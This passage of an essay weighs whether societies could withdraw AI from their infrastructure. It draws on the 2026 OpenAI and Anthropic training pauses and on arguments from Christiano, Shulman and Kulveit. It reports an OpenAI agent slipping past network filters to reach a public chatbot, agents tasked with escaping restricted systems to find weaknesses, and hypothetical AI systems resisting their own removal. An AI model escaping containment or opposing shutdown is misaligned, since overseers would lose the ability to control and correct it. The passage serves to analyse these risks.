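The September halt was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

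OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on October 1 and announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the first incident. Condon reports that the wider halt began around September 25, so it may have lasted only six days.

OpenAI's halt to tool use appears to have applied inside the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, and the news reports describe no interruption for outside users. A halt to customers' tool use could have disabled many of their agents.

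OpenAI also used AI to end the pause. Teams of agents tried to escape from its restricted systems, and engineers repaired the weaknesses the agents found. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that Bun and many other programs use. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It used the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that would better protect its models from theft. Customers had to wait for newer models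 but could apparently keep using the existing ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help improve future ones.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no company will slow down while its rivals continue, but they were short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to *Anthropic delays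 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a society could withdraw AI from its infrastructure. The developers stopped making new models but kept selling the old ones, so hospitals and banks didn't have to work without AI. A pause in development can keep dependence from growing, but it doesn't remove AI that is already in use.

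### Partial withdrawal and replacement

A society may never need to remove all its AI. For example, it could take models out of nuclear command and power grids but keep them in translation services and shopping apps. OpenAI's review of its research systems shows that a company can separate risky uses from safer ones, at least when it controls all the computers involved.

Withdrawing AI is harder if its uses are connected. A power company might remove AI from its control room but still buy weather forecasts and spare parts from companies that rely on it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in the economy to spread to politics, because companies that earn money from AI can use that money to influence laws and public opinion. A government that removes AI from one power grid could therefore protect that grid and still lose the ability to order further removals.

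Another model can also replace the one being removed, as at the Pentagon. If the problem is one supplier, this may be enough. A society that wants to give up AI entirely could first use trusted models to write manuals, build tests and train engineers, then switch the models off. That plan depends on starting while people still trust at least one model.

Competition gives a society more models to choose from, but it doesn't necessarily preserve ways of working without AI, since competitors can save money by not keeping people in practice. Competition could even reduce the number of separate AI systems. In a reply to Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that some countries might let one AI control their whole economy to gain an advantage over others. Human alternatives are likely to survive mainly where customers will pay more for them or regulators require them.

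### Why AI might differ from electricity

No modern country could give up electricity without many deaths, but people still control it. Governments set safety rules, change prices, close coal plants and approve new ones. People can therefore control a technology they can't abandon, as long as they can change how it works and who runs it.

AI might differ from other technologies because it can do the thinking that people use to control them. A government can decide to close a power station without using the station to make that decision. But if officials use AI to inspect AI systems and judge whether removing them is safe, a fault in the AI they use could affect the decision. Christiano warned that automated safeguards could fail in the same way as the systems they are meant to check.

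AI systems might also resist removal. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people would eventually be unable to reverse this because almost everyone doing anything in that world, by which he mostly meant the AI systems, would oppose the reversal. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Christiano's 2019 post that its wording hid an important point, which was that all effective armies would by then consist of robots, so people could not take back control by force.

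Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from electricity even if nothing resists its removal, because electricity made human work more productive, while AI could replace it. They note that about 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, while electricity spread to almost every workplace. A large and lasting fall in that share as AI spreads would be evidence that AI is different. If the share holds, their argument about lost influence is weaker.

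None of this applies to ordinary inherited code, such as a payroll program that Claude wrote last year, because such code can't advise anyone or resist deletion. The comparison with electricity fits it quite well, although far more people understand power stations than understand the payroll program.

People also disagree about whether such a change could happen without anyone noticing and responding. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The 2026 pauses interrupted that progress only briefly, but they show that companies can notice a warning and act on it. Christiano also expected some warnings, but he worried that if people dealt with small failures well, they might never get a medium-sized one that persuaded them to make larger changes.

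### Three thresholds

Removal is costly when an operator or government can afford it alone but would prefer not to. Examples include the Pentagon's removal of Claude and most of the replacements of human-written systems that governments have completed. Such removals can be enormously expensive, but the dependence is still reversible.

A company or country cannot remove AI alone if doing so would ruin it or do it more harm than good, although a group could succeed together. A bank that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might lose its customers, and a country that did the same might fear losing a war. Laws and treaties can help, as can payments to cover the cost of removal, such as those Congress made to telephone companies that removed Huawei's equipment.

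Removal is beyond all actors together when even unanimous agreement would not be enough. For a sudden withdrawal, that happens if

time needed to restore human operation > time essential services can last without AI

In the example with 1,000 remaining engineers, the country needs about 11 years to train enough people. If its systems could run for only three years without AI maintenance, switching the models off today would cause those systems to fail before the training was finished. But if the country could safely keep the models running for those 11 years, it could train people first and then withdraw AI. Removal would be impossible at any speed only if something also prevented that preparation, such as AI systems that resist it or a danger too urgent to allow the delay. There is no public evidence that any country has reached that point, but no country has tested how long its essential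 services would last without AI.
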